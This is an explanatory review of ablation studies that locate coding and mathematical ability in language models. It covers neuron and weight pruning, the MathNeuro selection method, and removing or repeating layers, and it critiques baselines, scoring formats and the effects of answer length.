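Pochinkov and Schoots estimate a neuron's importance from its activations on a sample of text, instead of deleting every neuron in turn. They tried four measures, which the table illustrates with two invented neurons' activations on four tokens.

| Measure | Definition | Neuron A (0, 0, 0, 8) | Neuron B (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | share of tokens with an activation above zero | 0.25 | 1 |
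| Mean absolute activation | average size of the activation, ignoring its sign | 2 | 2 |
| Root mean square | square root of the average squared activation | 4 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | typical distance of the activation from its own average | 3.46 | 0 |

The standard deviation gives neuron B zero importance, because its activation never changes and so carries no information about the text. Mean absolute activation gives the two neurons the same score, but it performed most reliably across models, and Pochinkov and Schoots used it for most of their experiments.

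They scored each neuron by dividing its importance for code by its importance for the Pile, with a small constant included in the ratio. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the damaged model, and repeated this until no MLP neurons remained. They recalculated the scores in case backup components took over after the first deletions. In one comparison, recalculating made little difference early on, but later, deleting neurons by their original scores oddly improved accuracy on code again.

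In OPT-6.7B, which has 6.7 billion weights, when the deletions had reduced accuracy on the Pile by 5%, they had reduced accuracy on code by about 35%. By the time accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, accuracy on the Pile had fallen by 20%. The ratio of the two losses therefore fell from 7:1 to 4:1, as one would expect if the most specialised neurons were deleted first. At one point perplexity had risen 64-fold on code and doubled on the Pile, equivalent to loss increases of 4.2 and 0.7 nats. A 20% drop in accuracy on general text is still considerable. The Pile also mixes different kinds of text, so a modest average loss could include a severe loss on one kind.

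Pochinkov and Schoots also ran the experiment in reverse, deleting the neurons that favoured the Pile and trying to keep the ability to code. Some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random deletion, but in general they could remove either ability selectively. The deletions aimed at code reduced accuracy by 80% on code and 20% on the Pile. If the reverse deletions reduced accuracy by half on the Pile and by less than half on code, the two sets of deletions would form a double dissociation, because each would harm its target more than the other set did.

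It is less clear what the deleted neurons contributed to coding. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether deleting them removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text laid out like a program. Much of code, such as line breaks and indentation, is easy to predict from its layout. When they left the 50 most common tokens out of the accuracy measure, the deletions looked slightly more selective, so the loss wasn't confined to such tokens.

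### A closer baseline and a different unit

The choice of baseline had a large effect. Python ability was harder to separate from coding in general than coding was from the Pile. *LLM Modularity*, a report on closely related experiments with OPT and Galactica models, measures separability by plotting accuracy on one kind of text against accuracy on the other as deletions proceed, then taking the area under the curve. The score is 0% if both abilities decline together in a straight line and 100% if one is lost completely before the other declines at all. Larger models scored roughly 65–75% for code against the Pile but only 20–35% for Python against code. The measure is crude, and the report doesn't adjust it for what random deletion would achieve, but the gap suggests that many neurons that look specific to a task when compared with general text are also used for closely related tasks.

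The kind of component also mattered. Pochinkov and Schoots compared MLP neurons with attention neurons, the individual numbers inside an attention head's output. As they deleted neurons from each model, they recorded the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile.

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
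| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

MLP neurons were more selective than attention neurons in three of the four models and about equally selective in Pythia. Whole attention heads did worse than either kind of neuron, with gaps of 15.1 to 18.9 points on a different accuracy measure, which fits the earlier finding that large units tend to be generic. Pythia is the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, although they had expected it to spread each ability over more neurons. The models also differ in other ways, including their training data, so this comparison can't establish whether dropout is the cause.

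An experiment on toxic comments showed a weakness in scoring neurons by their activations. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 0.5% of MLP neurons and 0.5% of attention neurons in Llama 2 7B that were most associated with toxic text. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second deletion of the same size, the score could drop to 0% and perplexity rose above 100,000. They attribute this to a few "critical neurons" in the MLP blocks, perhaps ones with very large activations that affect how the model rescales its residual stream.

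Such neurons are generic by any definition based on the damage from deleting them, yet they passed a filter meant to exclude generic neurons. The ratio score compares how active a neuron is on two kinds of text. A neuron slightly more active on toxic text can still be indispensable for all text, and the only way to find out is to delete it and test the model.

### From neurons to single weights

Deleting a neuron removes every weight into or out of it, even if only some of them serve the target task. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on removing unwanted abilities, found that ablating weights by importance worked much better than ablating neurons, and attributed the difference to weights being smaller units.

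Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, developed MathNeuro to find the weights that a model needs for mathematics and doesn't need for other language tasks. They score each weight by its size multiplied by the activity it receives:

importance of weight ij = sum over texts k of |W_ij| × ‖X_jk‖

Here W_ij is the weight from input j to unit i, and ‖X_jk‖ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over all the tokens of text k. Their product reflects how much the weight typically contributes to unit i. A small weight with a very active input can therefore score higher than a large weight whose input is usually near zero. The formula comes from Wanda, a method that compresses models by deleting the lowest-scoring weights, whereas MathNeuro uses the highest-scoring ones.

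Christ and colleagues calculate the scores once on maths problems and once on unrelated text. In each layer they take the top K% of weights on each list, then remove from the maths list every weight that is also on the other:

maths-specific weights = top K% on maths, minus those also in the top K% on unrelated text

This set difference avoids two problems with difference and ratio scores. It needs no added constant to guard against tiny divisors. It also uses only the ranking within each kind of text, so it is unaffected if one kind has longer passages and therefore higher scores throughout.

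### Six invented weights

In this example with invented numbers, a layer has six weights, and weights A and B receive the same input. The unrelated text consists of reading exercises.

| Weight | Size | Input activity on maths | Input activity on reading | Maths score | Reading score | Maths score / reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 20 | 8 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.20 | 20 | 8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
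| C | 0.32 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.30 | 10.5 | 11 | 3.15 | 3.3 | 0.95 |
| E | 0.60 | 4 | 9 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0.44 |
| F | 0.10 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

With K at 50%, the top three weights for maths are A, B and C, and the top three for reading are E, A and D. MathNeuro therefore selects B and C. It discards A, which has by far the highest maths score, because A also ranks second for reading. It keeps C and rejects D, although the two have nearly identical scores and C scores the same for reading as for maths.

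A larger K can also remove a weight that a smaller K had identified as specific to maths. If only the top weight on each list counts, the method selects A, but if the top two count, it selects only B.

A and B have the same ratio for a reason that applies to every model. A weight's size is the same whatever the text, so it cancels when one score is divided by the other, leaving only the ratio of its input's activity on the two kinds of text. All the weights that receive a given input therefore have the same relative preference for maths. Among them, MathNeuro selects those within a range of sizes:

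maths cut-off / input activity on maths ≤ |W_ij| < reading cut-off / input activity on reading

For A and B, the range is 3.2/20 = 0.16 to 3.3/8 = 0.41. B is within this range and A is above it. If the two tasks share an input, its largest weights are the most likely to appear on both lists and be discarded.

### Removing the selected weights

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on five models with about 1 to 8 billion weights: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three sizes of Llama 3. All but Phi had received extra training to follow instructions. The maths texts came from GSM8K, a set of multi-step school word problems. The unrelated texts came from either MMLU or RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exercises. They identified weights from 500 examples of each kind, set those weights to zero, and tested the model on 200 other GSM8K problems. They repeated this five times with different examples,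 and tried eight values of K from 0.01% to 15%.

The MathNeuro paper compared its results with three alternatives. The first used Wanda's scores without the subtraction, so weights important for both kinds of text stayed on the list. The second, LAPE, looks for neurons active mainly on one kind of text. The third randomly selected as many weights as MathNeuro had.

LAPE failed to find weights that maths depended on. Removing the top maths weights without the subtraction destroyed performance on everything. Removing the weights MathNeuro selected eliminated nearly all ability to solve GSM8K problems, but usually lowered MMLU and RACE scores by about as much as removing random weights did. In the 1-billion-weight Llama, MathNeuro selected only 1.84% of the weights with RACE as the unrelated text and 1.51% with MMLU.

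Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied the same procedure to three models. In Llama 3.2 1B, with RACE as the unrelated text and K at 0.1%, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 34.0% to about 6.3%, while accuracy on RACE fell from 37.9% to 37.6%. The contrast was less clear at other settings. The table gives some of their English results as percentages of the intact model's accuracy. The last column is the chance-corrected drop calculated from their figures. It assumes that guessing gives 25% accuracy, because both unrelated tests offer four options.

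| Model | Unrelated text | K | Change on GSM8K | Change on unrelated test | Accuracy above guessing lost on unrelated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | RACE | 0.1% | −81.5% | −0.8% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RACE | 5% | −93.5% | −20.1% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 0.1% | −80.3% | −7.6% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 5% | −91.8% | −27.5% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | RACE | 1% | −97.3% | −2.9% | 7% |
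| Qwen3 4B | MMLU | 1% | −96.6% | −6.8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RACE | 1% | −98.0% | −4.7% | 11% |

The correction matters most for the smallest model. Its accuracy on RACE started only 13 points above guessing, so a relative fall of 20% removed more than half of that margin. With K at 5%, the weights that MathNeuro selected in this model were clearly not specific to maths. The two larger models lost almost all of their ability on GSM8K and about a tenth or less on the unrelated test.

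### Long answers and strict formats

GSM8K also requires the model to write out a worked solution, whereas on RACE and MMLU it only has to choose an option. If general damage gave the model a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, it would get through a 150-token solution without going wrong only 22% of the time, but its multiple-choice answers would hardly suffer. Some of the damaged model's output looks like this kind of failure. When asked how much more money Betty needs for a wallet, the pruned Llama 3.2 1B kept repeating that her grandparents had given her $15.

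Other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In an example from MMLU, the same pruned model wrote a long, coherent explanation of a medical diagnosis. Christ and colleagues also tested pruned models on eight tasks they hadn't used to select the weights. Performance collapsed on all three maths tasks, including the multiple-choice MathQA. It mostly held up on the other five, which included predicting the text of Wikipedia articles. One of these five, a dialogue test called MuTual, isn't evidence either way, because scores stayed at the level of guessing whichever weights they removed.

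Answer format can distort the maths score in the other direction. Shomali and colleagues scored GSM8K in two ways. The strict score required the answer in a fixed wording, and the lenient score accepted a suitable number anywhere in the output. They removed about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, with K at 0.001% and RACE as the unrelated text, and its accuracy in English rose by 19.3% on the strict score but only 4.7% on the lenient one. With MMLU as the unrelated text, the strict score rose by 8.8% and the lenient score fell by 13.3%. The pruned model wrote shorter solutions and followed the format of the examples in the prompt more closely. If they had used only the strict score, removing the weights would have seemed to improve the model's maths.

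### Strengthening the weights instead

If the selected weights support mathematics, making them slightly larger might improve the model's mathematical performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied them by 1.1 in the smaller models and by 1.01 in the 8-billion-weight Llama. Accuracy on GSM8K rose by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 4–17% of its starting value, while scores on RACE and MMLU stayed about the same. When they repeated the experiment on MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy rose by 5–35% of its starting value. The best factors were smaller, between 1.01 and 1.05, and larger ones either gave no benefit or did harm.

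These gains are weaker evidence than the effects of pruning. On 200 problems, a rise of 3 percentage points means six more correct answers. Christ and colleagues reported the best of several values of K for each model, which tends to favour lucky results. Repeating the selection with new examples didn't remove this problem, because the 200 test problems stayed the same. Enlarging random weights also helped some models, though less consistently.

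Shomali and colleagues saw relative gains of up to 9.7% in Llama 3.2 1B, but English results in the two larger models ranged from a loss of 1.4% to a gain of 2.4%. They scaled the weights by a factor of 1.01 in those models and suspect that this was too small. In the solutions that scaling corrected, the reasoning was mostly unchanged but the arithmetic had improved. The weights may therefore have more to do with calculation than with working out how to solve a problem.

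### Near-ties and discarded weights

The invented weights C and D fell on opposite sides of the cut-off for trivial reasons. If a real selection consisted largely of such accidents, it would change with every new sample of text. Christ and colleagues tested this by running MathNeuro on different random samples. With 100 or more examples each of maths and unrelated text, about 95% or more of the selected weights were the same in two samples. Even a single maths problem and a single unrelated text gave a usable selection, although pruning it did more harm to other abilities, especially on MMLU.

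Weights do not change between samples, and the average activity of their inputs varies less as the sample grows, so a weight just above the cut-off will usually stay above it. The selection is therefore stable, but it can still be wrong. If C's scores never changed, it would be selected every time, even though it is no more important for maths than for reading.

One experiment by Shomali and colleagues gives indirect evidence on whether such borderline weights matter. They removed random portions of the selected weights and found that accuracy on GSM8K fell roughly in proportion to the share removed. Different random portions of the same size did similar damage, so it is unlikely that a handful of weights is responsible for the whole effect. Testing whether borderline weights contribute less would require grouping the selected weights by their distance from the two cut-offs and pruning each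 group separately.

Weight A, which mattered more for maths than for reading, is a more serious problem. With K at 15%, MathNeuro selected under 2% of all the weights in Llama 3.2 1B. More than four-fifths of the top maths weights were therefore also top weights for the unrelated text, and the method discarded all of them, however much higher they scored on maths. Because it can't identify a weight that both tasks use but maths uses far more, its selection is best read as a subset of the weights that maths depends on.

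The comparison with Wanda shows that removing the discarded weights along with the selected ones is catastrophic. But the two sets differ greatly in size, with one containing up to 15% of the weights in each layer and the other a small fraction of that. Size can't be the only reason for the difference, because in Llama 3.2 1B removing the unfiltered selection destroyed maths ability even with K at 0.01%. Some of the highest-scoring weights are evidently indispensable, as the critical neurons of Llama 2 were. It is still unclear how many of the other discarded weights matter more for maths than for ordinary text.

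Christ and colleagues found that as K increased in Llama 3.2 1B, performance on GSM8K fell until K reached 5%, then levelled off, and began to recover beyond 10%. They attribute the recovery to larger selections overlapping more between tasks. The invented example shows how this can happen, since raising K from one weight to two moved A from the selected group to the discarded one. The number of weights that appear specific to maths, and the damage from removing them, therefore depend partly on K.

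### Equal quotas in every layer

MathNeuro takes the same percentage of weights from each layer. Scores from different layers aren't directly comparable because typical activations vary with depth, so in a single ranking of the whole model, most of the selected weights might come from a few very active layers. But taking equal percentages also means that a layer with no role in mathematics contributes the same share of its weights to the maths list as an essential layer.

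Christ and colleagues found roughly equal numbers of selected weights in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. They suggest that the model distributes mathematical ability across its depth instead of concentrating it in a few layers. The count doesn't support that conclusion, because every layer started with the same quota, and the numbers could differ only if the maths and unrelated lists overlapped more in some layers than in others. To compare the layers' importance, an experimenter would need to remove the selected weights one layer at a time and measure the damage.

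Shomali and colleagues ran MathNeuro separately in English, German, French and Hindi, using translations of the same datasets, and measured how much the selected weights overlapped in each layer. Quotas affect this comparison between layers less than the previous one. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and fell towards both ends of the network, where it was close to that of random sets. Weights in the middle layers are therefore better candidates for a mathematical role that doesn't depend on the problem's language.

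Their random baseline is rather easy to beat, though. By their formula, two random selections with K at 1% would share only about 0.5% of the weights found in either. Real selections should overlap more than that even without any shared mathematics, because the score depends on a weight's size in every language, which makes weights close to zero unlikely to be selected in any of them.

### Which text counts as unrelated

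The subtraction removes whatever the maths problems have in common with the unrelated text. When that text is MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, including mathematics, weights that support mathematics may rank highly on its maths questions and be wrongly removed from the selection. Christ and colleagues kept all the subjects because most of the test is not mathematical. Shomali and colleagues removed mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science and other quantitative subjects to prevent maths weights from appearing general.

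RACE and MMLU led to similar conclusions, which is somewhat reassuring. But both consist of exam questions in English, and neither resembles a worked solution full of numbers. Subtracting them can't remove weights used for numerals in general or for writing out intermediate steps, so the selection might include weights that a model needs for a recipe or a train timetable as much as for algebra. When Pochinkov and Schoots compared Python with other code instead of the Pile, much of the apparent specialisation disappeared. Text that contains numbers and step-by-step explanations but requires no calculation would be a similarly demanding baseline for mathematics.

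Shomali and colleagues also measure harm to other abilities on the same dataset that supplied their unrelated text. Their method spares the weights that scored highest on that dataset, so a small loss there does not show that other abilities would be harmed as little. The unseen tasks in Christ and colleagues' study are therefore a better test of specificity.

Their random control has the usual weakness that removing generic weights can also do more damage than removing random ones. A more demanding control would remove the weights that are on the reading list but not the maths list. If this hurt reading more and maths less than removing the maths-specific weights does, the two sets would form a double dissociation. MathNeuro already calculates both lists, but Christ and colleagues left testing it on non-mathematical abilities to future work.

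## Removing whole layers: mathematics compared with factual recall

MathNeuro takes an equal share of weights from every layer, so it can't show whether mathematics depends on some layers more than others. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time and compared the harm to mathematics with the harm to factual recall. They concluded that mathematics relies on a few critical layers and recall does not.

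### Zeroing each layer of eight models

Nepal and colleagues used four versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The base version was trained only to predict text. The other three were trained further, one to follow instructions, one to imitate a stronger model's reasoning (distillation), and one to solve problems through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

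The experiment effectively deleted one layer at a time by setting all the weights and biases of its attention and MLP blocks to zero, so that neither block added anything to the residual stream. Each damaged model then wrote answers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, the 500 competition-style problems of MATH500, and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, such as how old Jimi Hendrix was when he died.

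In Qwen, layer 23 mattered most for mathematics, and the layers around it also mattered, but less. In Llama, the critical layers were 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60–80% from its starting level, while the largest drops on TriviaQA were only 10–30%. Those recall figures presumably leave out the earliest layers, which all later processing depends on. Removing layer 1 from Qwen, or either of the first two layers from Llama, left the model unable to write coherent text.

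The same layers were critical in all four versions of each model, at all five difficulty levels of MATH500 and in all seven of its branches of mathematics. Nepal and colleagues infer that these layers acquire their role during pre-training and keep it through later training. They also zeroed the attention and MLP blocks separately. Both blocks contributed to the drop at Qwen's layer 23 and Llama's layer 15, while the MLP accounted for nearly all of it at Llama's layer 18.

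The first version of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, from June 2025, stated that factual recall has no critical layers. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version states only that recall shows smaller drops. The weaker claim fits the results better, since removing a single layer can reduce a model's recall by up to 30%. The claims about mathematics are much the same in both versions.

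### How tokens cluster at each depth

To explore what the critical layers do, Nepal and colleagues looked at how tokens group together at each depth. They joined 14 MATH500 problems and their solutions into one long prompt, ran it through the model once, and sorted the tokens' vectors at each layer into 50 clusters. They compared each layer's clusters with those after the first layer, using normalised mutual information:

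NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2)

H is the entropy of a clustering, which measures how uncertain a random token's cluster is. I is how much knowing a token's cluster in C reduces the uncertainty about its cluster in D. Suppose the first layer puts "3" and "7" in one cluster and "+" and "=" in another. A later layer that keeps these pairs together scores 1. A layer that pairs "3" with "+" and "7" with "=" scores 0, because a token's old cluster gives no information about its new one.

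On the mathematics prompt, the score fell sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama. These ranges include the critical layers. On a prompt of 20 trivia questions and their answers, the score hardly fell. Nepal and colleagues suggest that a model has to relate different kinds of token, such as numbers and operators, to solve a mathematical problem, and that it does so in the critical layers.

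Nepal and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and it is weak evidence. The models only read finished solutions instead of solving problems. Each task had one prompt, and the results may not hold for other formats. The trivia prompt also had less varied tokens, which Nepal and colleagues think probably explains its flat curve. If they are right, the contrast may come from the text and not from how the model solves each task. A layer that changes the residual stream a lot also isn't necessarily important, as Hinostroza and colleagues found with cosine scores.

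Nepal and colleagues list further limits of their study. It covers two model families at one size, relies mainly on accuracy, and doesn't test combinations of layers or small groups of weights within layers.

### Small errors over many steps

As in the MathNeuro experiments, answer length may distort the comparison, because a trivia question usually needs one fact and a GSM8K problem needs a series of steps. If every step has the same chance of being right and the model never corrects itself, then

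accuracy on an answer of n steps = (accuracy per step)ⁿ

Suppose that removing a layer lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 95%. Accuracy then falls by 4 percentage points on one-step answers and about 18 on five-step answers. On ten-step answers it falls by about 30, from 90% to 60%.

By the same formula, if solutions took five steps, losing 17–28% of accuracy at each step would lower the final score by 60–80%, enough to explain the drops in mathematics. This per-step loss is within the 10–30% range that Nepal and colleagues report for the largest drops in recall. A layer that harmed a step of recall as much as a step of mathematics could therefore have produced both sets of figures. Real solutions don't follow the formula exactly, because some steps are harder than others and models sometimes correct their mistakes.

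Removing even one layer can badly damage a model's ability to solve problems that need long solutions. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, removed layers that ShortGPT, a compression method, rates as contributing least. Qwen3-8B's scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU declined gradually as more layers were removed. Its scores on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems with solutions thousands of tokens long, collapsed after one layer was removed and were near zero once a tenth of the layers were gone. Fine-tuning the damaged models on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore their ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Performance also broke down on graduate-level science questions when two or three layers were removed, so the problem was not confined to mathematics.

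Wang and colleagues also give examples of how solutions fail. With a single layer removed, one of their models, s1.1-7B (a descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B), correctly found that a problem involved the prime number 17, then wrote over and over that 17 divides 83521 − 17. A mathematics score would count this as a failure of mathematics, but a model that gets stuck in a loop can fail at any task that needs a long answer.

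Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, tried to separate the length of an answer from the reasoning it requires. They removed progressively larger blocks of layers from Llama-2 70B, choosing blocks whose input and output were most alike. Accuracy fell as soon as they removed any layers on both GSM8K and HellaSwag, even though HellaSwag only requires the model to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Accuracy on MMLU stayed roughly level over a wide range, even when the model gave longer answers by writing out its reasoning first. These results count against answer length as the full explanation for why some tasks are more sensitive to layer removal.

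The MMLU result is less decisive than it looks. The intact model's score fell from about 69% to 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, so the written steps evidently weren't helping it find the answer. If the answer doesn't depend on those steps, errors in them would do little further harm.

The recall test in the study by Nepal and colleagues has a similar complication. They prompted some versions of Llama to think step by step about trivia questions, and the distilled models reasoned at length before answering. Recall showed no large drops in these versions either, so output length alone doesn't explain the contrast with mathematics. But a trivia answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the response, so a false remark along the way did not necessarily affect the score. In a mathematical solution, each step usually depends on earlier results. A closer match would be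 a question that requires a chain of facts, such as one about the birthplace of a certain film's director, with several more links added.

### When every score falls to the floor

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) also found mathematics to be exceptionally fragile. They studied two small hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with methods of carrying information through a text that need less computation. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers that use one such method, linear attention, and six that use ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 layers, each with an attention path and a state-space path side by side. The state-space path keeps a running summary of the text.

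When Borobia and colleagues disabled all the components of one kind, GSM8K accuracy fell from 35% in Qwen and 40% in Falcon to 0% in three of the four cases and 3% in the other. MMLU accuracy fell to between 21% and 25% in all four cases, and guessing gives 25%. The models had lost everything they could lose on both tests, and GSM8K accuracy fell lower only because that test has no answer options to guess from. Borobia and colleagues call mathematics the most fragile capability they tested, but these results don't show that it is more fragile than factual recall.

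Borobia and colleagues also ran a milder, more informative test, disabling one path at a time in the first, middle or last third of Falcon. The table gives drops calculated from their scores and corrected for chance, taken as 0% for GSM8K and 25% for MMLU.

| Path disabled | Part of the model | Drop on GSM8K | Drop on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space | First third | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| State-space | Middle third | 0.30 | 0.36 |
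| State-space | Last third | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Attention | First third | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Attention | Middle third | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Attention | Last third | 0.35 | 0.05 |

Damage to the early layers destroyed both abilities. In the middle third, disabling either path did about the same harm to MMLU, but disabling attention eliminated GSM8K performance, while disabling the state-space path reduced it by less than a third. If general damage and long answers were the only causes of the GSM8K losses, two interventions that hurt MMLU almost equally should have hurt GSM8K by similar amounts.

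The state-space lesion in the middle third harmed MMLU more than the one in the last third, which harmed GSM8K more. This is the crossover pattern of a double dissociation, but the GSM8K difference is only 14 correct answers against 8 out of 50 problems, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two paths in the middle third is much more reliable, with 14 correct answers after the state-space lesion and none after the lesion to the other path.

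A random control in the same study shows how much one generic layer can distort an average. Disabling Qwen's six attention layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text to 625. This did more harm than a typical removal of six random layers, since four of the five random trials averaged only 350. The fifth trial included the first layer and reached 204,370. It raised the average across all five trials to 41,154, which makes the attention layers look unusually dispensable.

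### The same questions scored in different ways

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Only the first few layers seemed to matter when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the options, but removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially when the models had to generate an answer.

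The questions and the damage were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had to do to score a point. The model needs one useful set of probabilities to rank four options, but to write an answer it has to keep producing suitable tokens and finish in a form the scoring program recognises. Mathematics would therefore appear to depend more on the later layers when maths problems with written answers are compared with a knowledge test scored by probability, even if the subject made no difference. This could partly explain why damage to the later layers lowers GSM8K scores far more than MMLU scores in the table above.

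Nepal and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models write answers to both tests. But the MMLU result also shows that a test of mostly non-mathematical knowledge can depend on middle and deep layers. TriviaQA, with its short answers and lenient scoring, therefore seems an easy test to compare with mathematics.

Scoring by probability also makes mathematics look less dependent on particular layers. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, Song and colleagues found that removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most 6 points. Removing early layers caused the largest losses, and smaller losses continued into the middle of the network. Nepal and colleagues found critical layers at 15 and 18 in the same base model. The MathQA result doesn't refute their finding, because a model that can't write out its working may score too low on the test for its accuracy to fall much further.

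On GSM8K with written answers, Song and colleagues did find sharp drops in accuracy when they removed particular layers. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B caused some of the largest drops, which exceeded 50 points in the worst cases. The pattern was similar whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. The reappearance of layer 23 is probably a coincidence, since it lies about two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B's 36 layers but more than four-fifths of the way through Qwen-2.5-7B's 28.

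### Fluent answers with wrong sums

Long answers exaggerate differences between layers, so a sharp drop in mathematics accuracy isn't in itself evidence against the fragility explanation. If removing one layer lowers accuracy per step to 97% and removing another lowers it to 90%, accuracy on ten-step answers falls to 74% and 35%, and a 7-point gap becomes a 39-point gap. But the length of the answers can't change which layer's removal does more harm. If general damage explains the mathematics results, layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama must also be among the worst layers to lose for recall. Nepal and colleagues describe the differences between layers on TriviaQA as small fluctuations, and comparing the mathematics and TriviaQA curves layer by layer would show whether their dips coincide.

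The damaged models' answers are harder to explain by general damage. One problem asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the base version of Qwen correctly worked out that she reads 0.4 pages a minute and that the next step was to divide 120 by 0.4. But it got 2,400 instead of 300, then divided 2,400 by 60 and got 30 instead of 40. Without layer 15, the base version of Llama also chose a sensible method. It gave 20/8 as 4 instead of 2.5, correctly multiplied 120 by 4, then gave 480/60 as 96 instead of 8.

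Both answers are grammatical, stay on the question and take the right steps in the right order, and their only errors are in division. A model that had lost a fifth of its general competence at every step would probably also misread quantities, drift from the question or repeat itself, as some models in Wang and colleagues' study did. Other researchers have linked attention heads in Llama's layers 15 and 16 to arithmetic, which fits the example from layer 15. Shomali and colleagues likewise found that strengthening maths-specific weights mainly improved calculation.

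These are only two examples, and fluency is a weak substitute for measuring how much removing a critical layer raises the loss on ordinary text, which Nepal and colleagues did not do. TriviaQA questions require neither reasoning nor calculation, so comparing against them cannot distinguish the two. If the critical layers mainly carry out arithmetic, their role is narrower than mathematical reasoning.

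A one-step arithmetic test could help settle both points. If removing layer 23 made the model fail at 120 / 0.4 but not at a one-step trivia question, length could not explain the difference. If the model could still do single divisions without the layer, the errors in longer solutions would need another explanation. Adding a long task without numbers would show whether the layer also matters for extended answers in general. The OLMo layer mattered for maths instructions but hardly for coding ones, which suggests that some layers are selective, at least relative to some tasks.

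### Running layers twice

Instead of removing layers, experimenters can also send the residual stream through some of them a second time. The weights stay the same, but the model does more processing before it predicts a token. If mathematical ability depends on certain layers, an extra pass through them might improve mathematics more than other abilities.

The blog post *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (Ng, 2026) describes a search for useful repetitions in Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. The initial search used 16 maths questions and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a test of understanding people's emotions in social situations. Because 16 questions are too few for reliable scores, Ng then tested 397 of the best candidates on 120 maths questions and 139 scenarios. The maths questions covered only multiplication, square roots and cube roots. The table shows changes from the original model's score on a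 100-point scale.

| Layers repeated | Test sets | Maths | Emotional reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 34 | Small | +12.0 | +9.0 |
| 10, run three times | Small | +7.7 | +0.7 |
| 27, run twice | Small | −4.1 | +1.3 |
| 33, run twice | Large | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| 26 to 33 | Large | +2.8 | +10.1 |

On the small sets, repeating layer 10 seemed to help mathematics, and repeating layer 27 seemed to help only emotional reasoning. But these were the best-scoring of 448 ways of repeating a single layer, and their effects on emotional reasoning differed by less than one point. On the larger sets, the options that Ng judged best for the extra computation they required improved mathematics by the equivalent of two or three questions, and emotional reasoning by much more. Ng chose these options by their scores on the larger sets, so even these results favour lucky candidates somewhat.

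Ng proposes that the middle layers work in a common format that doesn't depend on language, so their output can serve as their input again. To support this, he compared the model's internal vectors for a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. Across the network, translations of the same sentence were more alike (0.92 by cosine similarity) than different sentences in the same language (0.88). The contrast became much stronger after he subtracted the average of the four vectors. But part of that contrast comes from the subtraction itself, because four vectors with their average removed must add up to zero, so if some pairs point in similar directions, others have to point in opposite ones. None of this evidence singles out layers for mathematics.

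In the peer-reviewed study *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) reached a different conclusion about where repetition helps. They duplicated self-attention layers in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights and tested them on ten language and reasoning tasks. Repeating a layer in the first tenth of the network raised scores by an average of 8.8% of their starting value. Repeating middle layers gave mixed results, and repeating late layers tended to lower scores. In brief checks on Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, repeating the first layer gave average gains of 8.4% and 6.8%.

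None of the ten tasks was a maths test, so this study can't show whether the early layers are especially useful for mathematics. The gains varied more between tasks than between models of different sizes. Relative gains also make small improvements on low scores look large. In the model with 160 million weights, the score for finding the odd word out rose from 0.25 to 0.34, a relative gain of 36% but only about eight more correct answers out of 86 questions.

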